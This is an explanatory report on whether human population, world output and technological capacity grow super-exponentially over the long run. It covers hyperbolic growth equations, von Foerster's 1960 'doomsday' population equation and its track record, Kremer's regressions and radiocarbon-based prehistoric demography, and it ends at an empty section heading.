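# Whether human technological capacity and energy use grow super-exponentially over long periods

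## What it means for growth to be super-exponential

A quantity grows super-exponentially when its growth rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Everyday talk of "exponential growth" tends to blur the difference between this and growth at a constant rate. Several long historical series appear to show this accelerating pattern. The earliest doublings of world output probably took millennia, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, as David Roodman noted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Economists, demographers, physicists and, more recently, artificial intelligence forecasters disagree about whether such series show one continuous acceleration or a few abrupt changes of pace, and about how reliable estimates for the distant past are.

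The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it increases in a year. Its doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by that percentage, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 0.1% takes 700 years.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. At 2% a year, a quantity doubles about every 35 years. The yearly gain gets bigger, because 2% of 200 is more than 2% of 100, and people often mistake this for a rising growth rate. On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications (1 to 10, 10 to 100), so the steepness of the curve shows the growth rate. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, while super-exponential growth, in which the rate itself rises, curves upward. The curve for a quantity that gains a fixed amount each year flattens, because the same gain is a shrinking percentage of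 a growing total.

A growth rate can rise in many ways. In double-exponential growth, the rate itself grows exponentially, for example from 2% a year now to 4% in 35 years and 8% in 70. In hyperbolic growth, the rate depends on how large the quantity has become.

### The growth equation

Hyperbolic growth follows the equation

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the quantity, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the acceleration exponent. If B is zero, size drops out and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the quantity doubles its growth rate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 for gross world product (GWP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year) since 10,000 BCE. With that exponent, doubling GWP multiplies its growth rate by about 1.46.

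Some writers reserve "hyperbolic" for the case B = 1, in which the curve is a true hyperbola. This report uses it for any B above zero, because all such curves share the controversial feature of reaching infinity in a finite time.

Two isolated populations that each grow at 2% also grow at 2% when counted together, so exponential growth does not require any interaction between them. In the equation, which a 1960 paper applied to world population, joining the two makes both grow faster if B is above zero. That is plausible if people copy one another's inventions, and less so if they mainly compete for land.

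The doubling times follow directly. Once y has doubled, the growth rate at every stage of the next doubling is 2^B times what it was at the same stage of the last. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(−B) times as long. With B = 1 each doubling takes half the time of its predecessor; with B = 0.55 it takes about 68%. Doubling times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. So infinitely many doublings fit into a limited number of years, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Solving it gives the size at time t as

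y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

where T is that date. The time left is

T − t = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

with the growth rate written as a fraction. If B = 1 and the quantity is growing at 2% a year, infinity is 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years away. The first doubling takes 25 of those years, the second 12.5, the third a little over 6. If B = 0.55 and growth is 3%, the answer is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years.

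The table compares four quantities that all start out growing at 2% a year. In the double-exponential case, described above, the growth rate doubles every 35 years.

| Kind of growth | 1st doubling (years) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | never |
| Double-exponential | 26 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 4.6 | never |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 29 | 20 | 13 | 9 | 0.9 | 91 |
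| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 0.05 | 50 |

Double-exponential growth and hyperbolic growth with B = 0.55 are nearly indistinguishable for the first three or four doublings, but they diverge later. The double-exponential doubling times shrink roughly like 1/n, where n counts the doublings. The sum of such terms grows without limit, so double-exponential growth becomes extremely fast but remains finite on every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives another example of super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity, in which a quantity grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next, with the rate continuing to rise by ten percentage points a month.

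Mathematicians call the date T a finite-time singularity. Nobody expects a real population or economy to become infinite, so the useful question is how long before T, and at what size, the hyperbolic equation stops describing it. One reason the equation must fail is that it assumes each gain instantly helps to produce the next, whereas people need time to adopt an invention or raise a child. Forethought shows that if each cycle of feedback takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each cycle. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) applies a similar idea to population, arguing that growth should leave the hyperbolic path once the time remaining to the singularity is comparable with a human life. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, took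 the singularity as a sign of an abrupt transition to a new regime. That reading goes further than the algebra, which shows that the equation must fail but not what replaces it.

The formula for the time left can also be used to test whether a series is hyperbolic, because the date T it gives should then stay the same as the years pass. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, applied this test to estimates of world output. Growth between about 0 and 500 CE implied a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implied one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implied one in the later twentieth century. These dates agree fairly well for data this rough. But growth then fell well behind the trend, and no singularity occurred in the later twentieth century.

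On an ordinary logarithmic plot, hyperbolic growth climbs ever more steeply toward a vertical line at T. It becomes a straight line if the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and counts the years remaining before T. Roodman plotted GWP this way with 2047 as the end date, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared as small deviations from a straight line. This method requires choosing the end date first, and it gives the 90 years from 1947 to 2037 as much room as the 9,000 years before 1047. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, avoided choosing an end date in a second chart by plotting growth rates against size. When both axes of that chart are logarithmic, hyperbolic growth is a rising line with slope B and exponential growth is a flat line. The data look much noisier on this chart because small errors in two estimates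 of size can make a large error in the growth rate between them.

### Fast growth, faster growth and accelerating growth

People can claim that the growth rate is high now, that it is higher than it once was, or that it is still rising. An extrapolation toward infinity depends on the third claim. People arguing about long-run growth often establish one of these claims and then assume another.

Growth can be fast by historical standards without being super-exponential, which requires the growth rate itself to rise. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman reports, had fallen by half by 2020. At a rate of about 1%, population doubles in 70 years, which is very fast compared with the past ten thousand years, but the rate has been falling for half a century. Income per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, at an average of 1.7% a year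 in Roodman's figures. That growth is exponential, at a rate that would have been extraordinary in any earlier age.

Technology can also keep improving for a long time while its growth rate falls. Economists measure technology by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Their standard theories assume that this productivity grows exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that it instead rises by increments that do not scale with its level. If so, its growth rate gradually falls.

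### Why a rising growth rate does not prove hyperbolic growth

A series whose growth rate has risen for centuries need not be hyperbolic. Suppose an economy has two sectors that never affect each other, each growing at a constant rate. The old one starts at 1,000 units and grows at 0.1% a year, and the new one starts at 1 unit and grows at 3%. The economy's overall growth rate rises for centuries as the new sector becomes a larger share of the total, but it never reaches 3%.

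| Year | Old sector | New sector | Total | Growth rate of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1,105 | 19 | 1,124 | 0.15% |
| 200 | 1,221 | 369 | 1,591 | 0.77% |
| 300 | 1,350 | 7,099 | 8,448 | 2.54% |
| 400 | 1,492 | 136,423 | 137,915 | 2.97% |
| 500 | 1,648 | 2,621,859 | 2,623,507 | 3.00% |

The total's growth rate is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by their shares of the economy. It rises because the faster sector's share rises, and it rises most quickly when the sectors are about equal in size (around year 242 here). It can never exceed 3%.

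An observer in year 300 who has only the figures for years 200 and 300 sees that the total has multiplied by 5.3 and its growth rate by 3.3. This fits the growth equation with B at about 0.71, and by the formula for the time left, the total would become infinite in 55 years. But a century later, the economy is still finite and growing at 2.97%. The observer calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the relation between size and growth would stay the same outside the range of the data.

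Hanson modelled world history as a combination of this kind, with hunting, farming and industry as successive growth modes. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* likewise treats the modern rise in growth rates as a possible one-off transition. Better data might not settle such disputes. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) used far cleaner data on six measures of computing, storage and communication hardware. They could reject a constant growth rate in all six, but could not distinguish a hyperbolic curve from two exponentials joined at a break. A double exponential fit nearly as well, although the three curves diverge widely when extended into the future.

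### What stands in for technological capacity

No single series measures technological capacity, because inventions as different as ploughs and vaccines have no common unit. Researchers instead use substitutes that capture different things. Population is a reasonable one for most of history because, as Hanson explains, new productive abilities mainly led to more people living near subsistence. It became a poorer measure once wealth began to grow faster than population. Gross world product (GWP) covers the modern period better, and Roodman prefers it as an indicator of the capacity to innovate, but it also rises when more workers do the same things. Energy and material use measure the physical scale of activity but miss improvements that get more out of each tonne of fuel. Technical measures such as calculations per second track capability directly, but each covers only one narrow field. Counts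 of publications and patents measure the output of research but not the importance of each item.

Whether growth counts as exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it, even when neither scale is wrong. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when Forethought measures it by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Changing the scale can also change the exponent of hyperbolic growth without changing the date of the singularity. If a hyperbolic quantity has exponent B, its square has exponent B/2 and grows at twice the rate. These two changes cancel in the formula for the time left, so both quantities reach infinity on the same date. An exact value of B therefore applies only to one particular series, but the singularity also occurs in any other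 measure that would have to become infinite along with it.

### Why AI forecasters use the long-run record

AI forecasters care about this history because it affects how surprising another large rise in growth rates would be. Some also think that machines able to replace human labour could remove a constraint on growth, because machines, unlike people, can be multiplied at will. AI Impacts raises this possibility.

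They most often try to date the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term at Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defining it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under a more detailed definition, AI could qualify in several ways, such as by doing all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition, or by performing, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. The term is deliberately broader than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can), since a system with large gaps in its abilities could still transform the world through one important field.

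Readers tended to imagine transformative AI as too small a change, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. In these charts, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is still far from obvious what would make an advance in AI "comparable" to the industrial revolution. The definition of transformative AI also contains no growth rate, so inferring much faster growth in GWP from a forecast of transformative AI, or the reverse, requires a further argument.

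## World population estimates and the 1960 equation that reached infinity in 2026

World population is the longest data series used as a proxy for technological capacity, and the source of the best-known prediction of a finite-time singularity. In 1960, three engineers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic equation to it and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The equation's accuracy after 1960 is easy to check, but how well it fits the previous two thousand years is much harder to establish, because for most of that time nobody counted most of the people alive.

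### Where the totals come from

Population totals from 1950 onward come mainly from the United Nations, whose demographers combine national censuses with records and surveys of births, deaths and migration. Few countries held regular censuses before the nineteenth century, so for earlier periods historians rely on state tax and conscription records. China's Han dynasty recorded nearly 60 million people in 2 CE. This is exceptionally good evidence for its time, but scholars still have to guess how many households officials missed. For places without any records, they multiply the inhabited area by a population density that seems plausible for the way people lived there.

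Much of the long-run literature relies on two works of this kind. *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, draws a population curve for each country, mostly starting around 400 BCE. For the Stone Age, *The Human Population* (1960), by the ecologist Edward Deevey, multiplies an assumed number of people per square kilometre at each stage of toolmaking by the area then inhabited, which gives about 125,000 people a million years ago.

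The US Census Bureau publishes a table that compares several authors' estimates and gives the lowest and highest for each date. The estimates range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE, 5 to 20 million for 5000 BCE, and 170 to 400 million for 1 CE. These ranges probably understate the uncertainty, since authors borrow from one another and can agree without independent evidence.

The economist Michael Kremer used a population series from one million BCE to 1990 in an influential 1993 paper. Garfinkel traced its figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph. The numbers seem to come from a rule of thumb, because they double almost exactly every thousand years: 7 million people in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000. These four figures are therefore a single guess and shouldn't be treated as separate observations in a statistical analysis.

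Given the Census Bureau's ranges, the population could have grown by an average of anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09% a year between 5000 BCE and 1 CE. Growth was certainly slow by modern standards, but the totals are too imprecise to show whether it was speeding up during those five thousand years.

### The reasoning and the fit

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from biologists' usual assumption that crowding slows the growth of animal populations, because animals compete for food and attract predators. This assumption produces an S-shaped growth curve that levels off, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

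Heinz von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and he and his two students thought this assumption might fail for creatures that can communicate. People can form coalitions. If the coalitions keep growing and linking up, the whole species eventually behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may also be a more effective one, so the growth rate could rise with the number of people. They wrote this as

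growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ is a constant. This is the growth equation of the previous section, with the acceleration exponent B equal to 1/k. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date of the singularity, which they called doomsday.

They searched encyclopaedias, almanacs and demographic tables for estimates of world population, discarded those that seemed to be copies of others, and kept 24, dating from the time of Christ to 1958. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, so B is about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

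The equation gives a 1960 population of 2.8 billion, which is 179 billion divided by 64.1 (the 66.87 years then remaining until doomsday, raised to the power 0.99). Each doubling takes about half the time left, so the doubling time was about 34 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it would have fallen to about five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025.

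The 7% gap over two thousand years is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends heavily on which early estimates the three researchers found. A comparison with the Census Bureau's ranges shows this.

| Year | Census Bureau's range (millions) | 1960 equation (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170–400 | 95 |
| 1000 | 254–345 | 187 |
| 1500 | 425–540 | 362 |
| 1650 | 470–545 | 504 |
| 1800 | 813–1,125 | 833 |
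| 1900 | 1,550–1,762 | 1,481 |

From 1650 on, the equation's values fall within or close to the range of estimates. Before that they are too low, and the value for 1 CE is little more than half the lowest estimate. The 1960 sample had 24 data points, so a single estimate of 170 million for 1 CE would have pushed the typical gap above 7%. The sample's early figures must therefore have been considerably lower. If the larger modern estimates are right, population rose more slowly over the first sixteen centuries than the equation implies, and the equation fits closely for about three centuries rather than twenty.

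The fit also provides little evidence about coalitions, because any process that makes the growth rate rise in proportion to population would produce the same curve. Von Foerster and colleagues did not measure cooperation separately and referred only in general terms to cities and mass communication.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also runs its equation backwards. The equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not far from Deevey's guess. It also puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

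### How precise the date was

The stated margin of 5.5 years either way runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032, which is too wide to single out Friday, 13 November 2026. The equation's date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but rounding to two decimals leaves a range of about four days. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

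Even the 5.5-year margin is too narrow, because it assumes that the equation is correct and that the estimates err independently. A later singularity date with a larger exponent k also produces a similar curve over the years for which there are data. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the constants, suggests trying a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. That lowers B to about 0.85 and delays the singularity by more than seventy years.

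"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" expresses more confidence than this. It says that, with the equation and the population figures of their day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It claims a precision of about ten years for its own prediction.

### Track record after 1960

The table compares the equation's population figures with United Nations estimates for three dates. The last column gives the equation's growth rate, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the equation reaches infinity.

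| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate required by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

For three decades the equation held up well, and if anything its estimates were too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). Population was ahead of the equation in both years. The equation gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion, and 4.7 billion for 1987, when the total passed 5 billion. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts population still ahead in 1994, while the historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says that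 it began to fall behind around 1993. The two curves crossed at about that time, so small differences between data sets are enough to explain the disagreement.

But the agreement in 1993 was a coincidence. World population was then growing at about 1.5% a year, half the rate the equation required. On Roodman's figures, the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, a rate the equation does not reach until about 1980. Population had therefore risen above the equation's values in the 1960s, and it fell back toward them over the following decades. A comparison of totals would have supported the equation until the early 1990s, about twenty years after a comparison of growth rates could have shown that the acceleration had stopped.

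More recent United Nations estimates put the peak growth rate slightly higher and earlier, at between 2.2% and 2.3% in 1963, when China was recovering from the famine of 1959–61. By either estimate, the growth rate stopped rising within a decade of the paper's publication. It has since fallen to about 0.84%, which adds some 70 million people each year. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives the current population as 8.3 billion. The equation gives a growth rate of 0.84% for about 1909.

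Because of this slowdown, the formula for the time left to a singularity now gives a later date. With B at 1.01 and the 1968 growth rate of 2.1%, population would reach infinity in 47 years, in 2015. With the 2026 growth rate of 0.84%, it would take 118 years, until the 2140s.

The doubling times show a similar pattern. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives 1805, 1926, 1974 and 2022 as the years when world population reached 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion. The doublings therefore took 121, 48 and 48 years, compared with 95, 47 and 23 under the 1960 equation. Growth was not exponential over the last two doublings, even though they took the same time, because the growth rate rose during the first part of those 96 years and fell during the rest.

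Limits on human reproduction would have kept the population from following the equation all the way to 2026 in any case. Hart puts the birth rate in 1960 at 32 per thousand people a year. Even if nobody had died, that birth rate would have produced growth of only 3.2% a year, and the equation's growth rate passes 3.2% at the end of 1995. For the population to stay on the curve after that, women would have needed to have far more children than they did at the height of the population boom.

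Demographers were unconvinced from the start. *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961, then an exchange with Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton, and the argument, much of it about method, continued into 1962. Demographers projected population from births and deaths in each age group and tended to expect growth to settle down. Von Foerster and his students fitted an equation directly to total population and argued that people's ability to communicate was one of the causes of growth. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) reports, from von Foerster's papers, that he had written a withering reply to one letter before the editors told him it was a joke.

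The demographers' approach was better suited to the slowdown that followed, because it came from falling births, which show up in age-by-age figures long before they change the trend in total population. This doesn't mean every forecast they made was right. For some years after 1960, population grew faster than the equation predicted, so a method that expected growth to settle down soon would have done worse than the equation over that period.

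### What von Foerster meant by it, and what people said in 2026

According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in the date and was using the equation to get attention. MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, never broke character in his published replies, and did not write about human population again after the debate. In an early draft, humanity would "choke" to death, but the authors changed the word to "squeezed".

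As the date approached, the paper was back in the news and in *Science*, the journal that had published it. Javier Birchenall wrote a retrospective there, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), which covered the model's novelty, early successes and eventual failure, according to Rocha (2026) in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster in person, thought Birchenall had missed how tongue-in-cheek it was. In his reading, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolating from past data fails for systems that adapt, and that people should act on population growth before finite resources forced them to.

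Rocha's account fits the end of the paper better than the middle. In the middle, the authors wrote with apparent seriousness that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. At the end, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or reducing the average family to slightly more than two children.

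On the day, Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, in which von Foerster and his coauthors called for people to do so and were almost right about the size of the change. By Hart's figures, births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people, and the average number of children per woman has fallen from five to 2.2. The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and the large generations born earlier are still having children.

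The three engineers did not foresee that this would happen without any global control mechanism. Some governments pressed for smaller families, China's most forcefully, but births also fell across countries with very different policies. This fall in births, following an earlier fall in deaths, is known as the demographic transition and is the main reason the growth rate of world population began to fall.

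### Other attempts to relate growth to population size

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer tested the relationship between population and its growth rate without fitting a doomsday date. He regressed the average growth rate over each period in his series on the population at the start of that period. Each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher. The fitted line passes close to the origin, so the growth rate was roughly proportional to population and B was near 1. Kremer explained the relationship by supposing that more people produce more ideas.

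The slope of Kremer's line comes mostly from the last few centuries, because all the periods before 1500 have populations of around half a billion or less and growth rates close to zero, so they sit together in one corner of the graph. The estimates for recent centuries are much better, and the slope would change little even if the figures that Garfinkel criticised were revised heavily. But for the same reason, a good overall fit is weak evidence that the relationship held for thousands of years before that. It does not hold now. Extended to 8.3 billion people, Kremer's line gives growth of more than 4% a year, about five times the actual rate.

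Errors in the population estimates can also weaken the pattern that Kremer's regression found, in which larger populations grew faster. If a historian puts the population too high at one date, it will look larger than it was and its growth up to the next estimate will look too slow. Weak data therefore do not necessarily count against Kremer's conclusion, although figures that one person made up to look smooth can bias it in either direction.

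In 2001, Johansen and Sornette estimated that population and economic output would reach a common singularity in 2052 ± 10. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and treated the slowdown as the rounding-off that real systems show before a singularity. This interpretation is hard to refute because both acceleration and its end count as evidence for the same date. Their central estimate is 25 years later than the one from 1960. One would expect a later date if growth had left the hyperbolic path and analysts kept fitting new curves to it.

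Corey Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) instead asked when the relationship between growth and population size changed sign. They found that the growth rate rose with population until about the middle of the twentieth century, but has fallen as population has increased since the early 1960s. This agrees with the peak in the United Nations figures. *Doomsday* therefore fitted almost all of the accelerating phase, just before it ended.

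A single hyperbola may be too simple even for the earlier period. Ron Nielsen argued in the mid-2010s that population followed three separate hyperbolic stretches, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950, with transitions between them. This division addresses the 1960 equation's problems before 1650 and allows for the Black Death. However, each stretch has its own constants, and adding constants improves a curve's fit whether or not the theory behind it is right. The first stretch, which covers more than three quarters of the period, rests on the same kind of thin evidence as Kremer's early figures. Testing it requires data independent of historians' guesses about total population, which archaeologists have tried to provide by counting radiocarbon dates.

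## Archaeological evidence on population growth before written records

Archaeologists have radiocarbon-dated well over a hundred thousand pieces of charcoal, bone and other remains, usually to find out how old a particular hearth or grave was. Many now also use the dates to roughly estimate how populations changed. If twice as many people lived in a region at one time as at another, they should have left about twice as much rubbish, and a large collection of dates should include about twice as many from that time. The dates show bursts of faster growth lasting a few centuries, but so far no single acceleration lasting millennia.

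### How dates become a population curve

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. The carbon-14 then decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate a sample's age from how much remains, usually to within several decades.

Researchers must first calibrate each radiocarbon date, because the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied over time. They convert the laboratory's figure to calendar years using a curve built from material of known age, such as tree rings. The curve has wiggles and flat stretches, so one measurement can match several periods. Calibration therefore gives each sample a spread of probabilities over many calendar years.

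Archaeologists then add up these probabilities, year by year, for all the samples from a region. The result, called a summed probability distribution, is jagged, so they usually smooth it, for example by replacing each year's value with the average over the surrounding century or two. The height of the final curve represents relative population, so it can show that a population doubled but not how many people there were.

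Adding up the probabilities that samples belong to a period hides how uncertain their dates are. Crema (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*, compares a period with ten securely dated samples to one with a hundred samples that each have a 10% chance of belonging to it. Both sum to ten, but there is only a 13% chance that the second period has exactly ten samples.

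### What distorts the curve

Old material is less likely to survive, which makes early populations look too small. This matters a great deal for super-exponential growth. Todd Surovell and colleagues estimated the loss from volcanic deposits, and archaeologists often use their formula to correct for it. If people had left the same amount of material every year, the amount surviving today would be proportional to

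1 / (t + 2,176)^1.39

where t is the sample's age in years. This is the same kind of equation that von Foerster and his students fitted to world population. A population that never grew at all would leave a record that seems to grow hyperbolically, with an acceleration exponent B of about 0.72. Its apparent growth rate would rise from 0.01% a year 12,000 years ago to 0.03% a year 2,000 years ago. Those are small numbers, but so are the real growth rates of the period. Anyone who finds slow acceleration over many millennia in uncorrected dates may have found only decay, and the correction is itself an average over very different soils and climates.

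Archaeologists also date some places and periods more heavily than others. In one European database that Crema describes, a single site has 184 dates, while more than half of the 4,213 sites have one each. Researchers often merge dates that are close together at the same site, but then they are counting occupied sites, and that count can change simply because people move from scattered farms into villages. Interest in the first farmers may have produced extra dates from the time when population is thought to have taken off. For recent periods, archaeologists have cheaper and more precise dating methods, so they use radiocarbon less, and the curves fall towards the present even where population was rising.

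Changes in people's habits can also affect the number of radiocarbon dates. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, an earlier study led by Mauricio Lima, notes that this number may track a society's total energy use more closely than its population. Growth in energy use per person would then look like population growth.

Calibrating radiocarbon dates creates false peaks and plateaus. Adding samples doesn't help, because every sample from the same stretch of the calibration curve is distorted in the same way. Crema warns that the problem is worst for changes lasting less than about 500 years, and that smoothing mostly hides it.

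### Waves of accelerating growth

In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024), Lima, Gayo and colleagues made the most direct search for super-exponential growth in these data. They asked whether prehistoric populations grew faster as they got larger, as world population did between 1650 and 1970. They divided p3k14c, a global database of checked and mapped archaeological dates, into 17 world regions and kept the eight that seemed least affected by uneven research while still covering every continent inhabited in prehistory. They rejected Southern Asia, for example, because it had many dates from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago and none before or after.

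For each region they summed the dates over the past 15,000 years, smoothed the curve with a 200-year moving average and added up the values in steps of 30 years, or about one generation. They then fitted this model:

growth per generation = R − c × x − w / x

Here x is population size, as measured by the dates, and R is the highest growth rate the population could reach. The term w/x represents the effect of cooperation. It lowers the growth rate of small populations, which have too few people to overcome dangers or exploit difficult resources, and it shrinks as the population grows. The term c × x represents competition for resources, which increases with population. The growth rate therefore rises at first, peaks when x equals the square root of w/c, and then falls.

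The researchers found wave after wave of this kind, among foragers as well as farmers.

| Region | Main upward shift (years ago) | Period of expansion (years ago) | Waves of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 10,440 | 12,000–8,000 | 8 |
| Europe | 6,390 | last 8,000 | 10 |
| East Asia | 5,700 | 8,500–3,400 | 8 |
| South America | 4,500 | 7,000–600 | 9 |
| West Africa | 3,900 | last 7,000 | 7 |
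| North America | 2,700 | last 3,700 | 5 |
| South Africa | 2,600 | last 7,000 | 8 |
| Australia | 2,300 | last 4,300 | 5 |

The waves lasted 365 years on average, and most lasted between 250 and 450. Lima and colleagues found that the model fitted all but two of the waves they tested, one of five in North America and one of six in the Middle East. They had counted eight waves in the Middle East but fitted the model to only six. They conclude that the industrial revolution was a recent case of an old process, in which larger populations innovate more and innovation supports larger populations, with fossil fuels as the new ingredient.

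I would be a mistake to read this as support for a hyperbola stretching back to the Ice Age.

Each wave has its own values of R, c and w, and each wave ends. Growth would have accelerated across the waves only if later ones grew faster than earlier ones, and the paper does not report that comparison. The model is also not hyperbolic. Even without competition, the growth rate could only rise towards R, so the population would settle into exponential growth and never approach a singularity.

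Another problem is that Lima and colleagues fitted the model only to waves of unbroken growth. Each wave starts where the curve turns upward and ends where it stops rising, so the growth rate is close to zero at both ends and higher in the middle. Almost any smooth series that rises and falls, including a sine wave, would produce the same pattern. The good fits are therefore weak evidence for cooperation, which the researchers inferred largely from the shape of the curve.

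The 200-year average makes this worse. If the number of dates in a region doubled overnight, the average would spread the jump over two centuries and the uncertainty in each date would smooth it further, so growth would seem to start slowly, speed up and slow down again. The typical wave is less than twice as long as the averaging window, and its length falls within the range where Crema expects calibration to distort the data most. One could check for this by simulating dates from a steadily growing population, processing them the same way and counting the waves that appear. Lima and colleagues don't describe such a test.

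This kind of check overturned a result about Rapa Nui. Lima's team had found that environmental limits on population best explained the island's dates. Di Napoli and colleagues allowed for sampling error and calibration in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), and according to Crema, they found that they could not distinguish between the competing models using the dates.

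### Are the waves real?

Some of the fluctuations in the radiocarbon record probably reflect real changes in population, at least in Europe. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (Wirtz, Antunes and colleagues, 2024) used 178,833 radiocarbon dates from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago, about half of them European. It found alternating booms and busts on all six inhabited continents, with each full cycle typically lasting four to eight centuries. For Europe, it compared the result with 20 reconstructions based mostly on other evidence, such as numbers of settlements, and the peaks in the two records were less than 75 years apart. It had no such check for the other continents, where dates are also scarcer.

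Their explanation differs from Lima's. European growth rates rose and fell with the stability of the climate, and the two were in the same phase about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected for unrelated series. Stability mattered much more than whether the climate was warm or cold, wet or dry. Growth on every continent also tended to be high when the Sun was less active. The solar link needs some caution because solar activity affects how much carbon-14 forms in the atmosphere, and the researchers' solar record comes partly from carbon-14. They tested for a calibration artefact and ruled it out.

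If Wirtz and colleagues are right, several centuries of stable climate could raise both population and its growth rate, without the larger population causing the faster growth. Their best model combined climate and solar activity with a tendency for busts to follow booms, so population size may still have played a part. Their results can't show whether growth accelerated over the whole 6,000 years, because they removed the long-term trend from every series before comparing them.

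### The long-run rate

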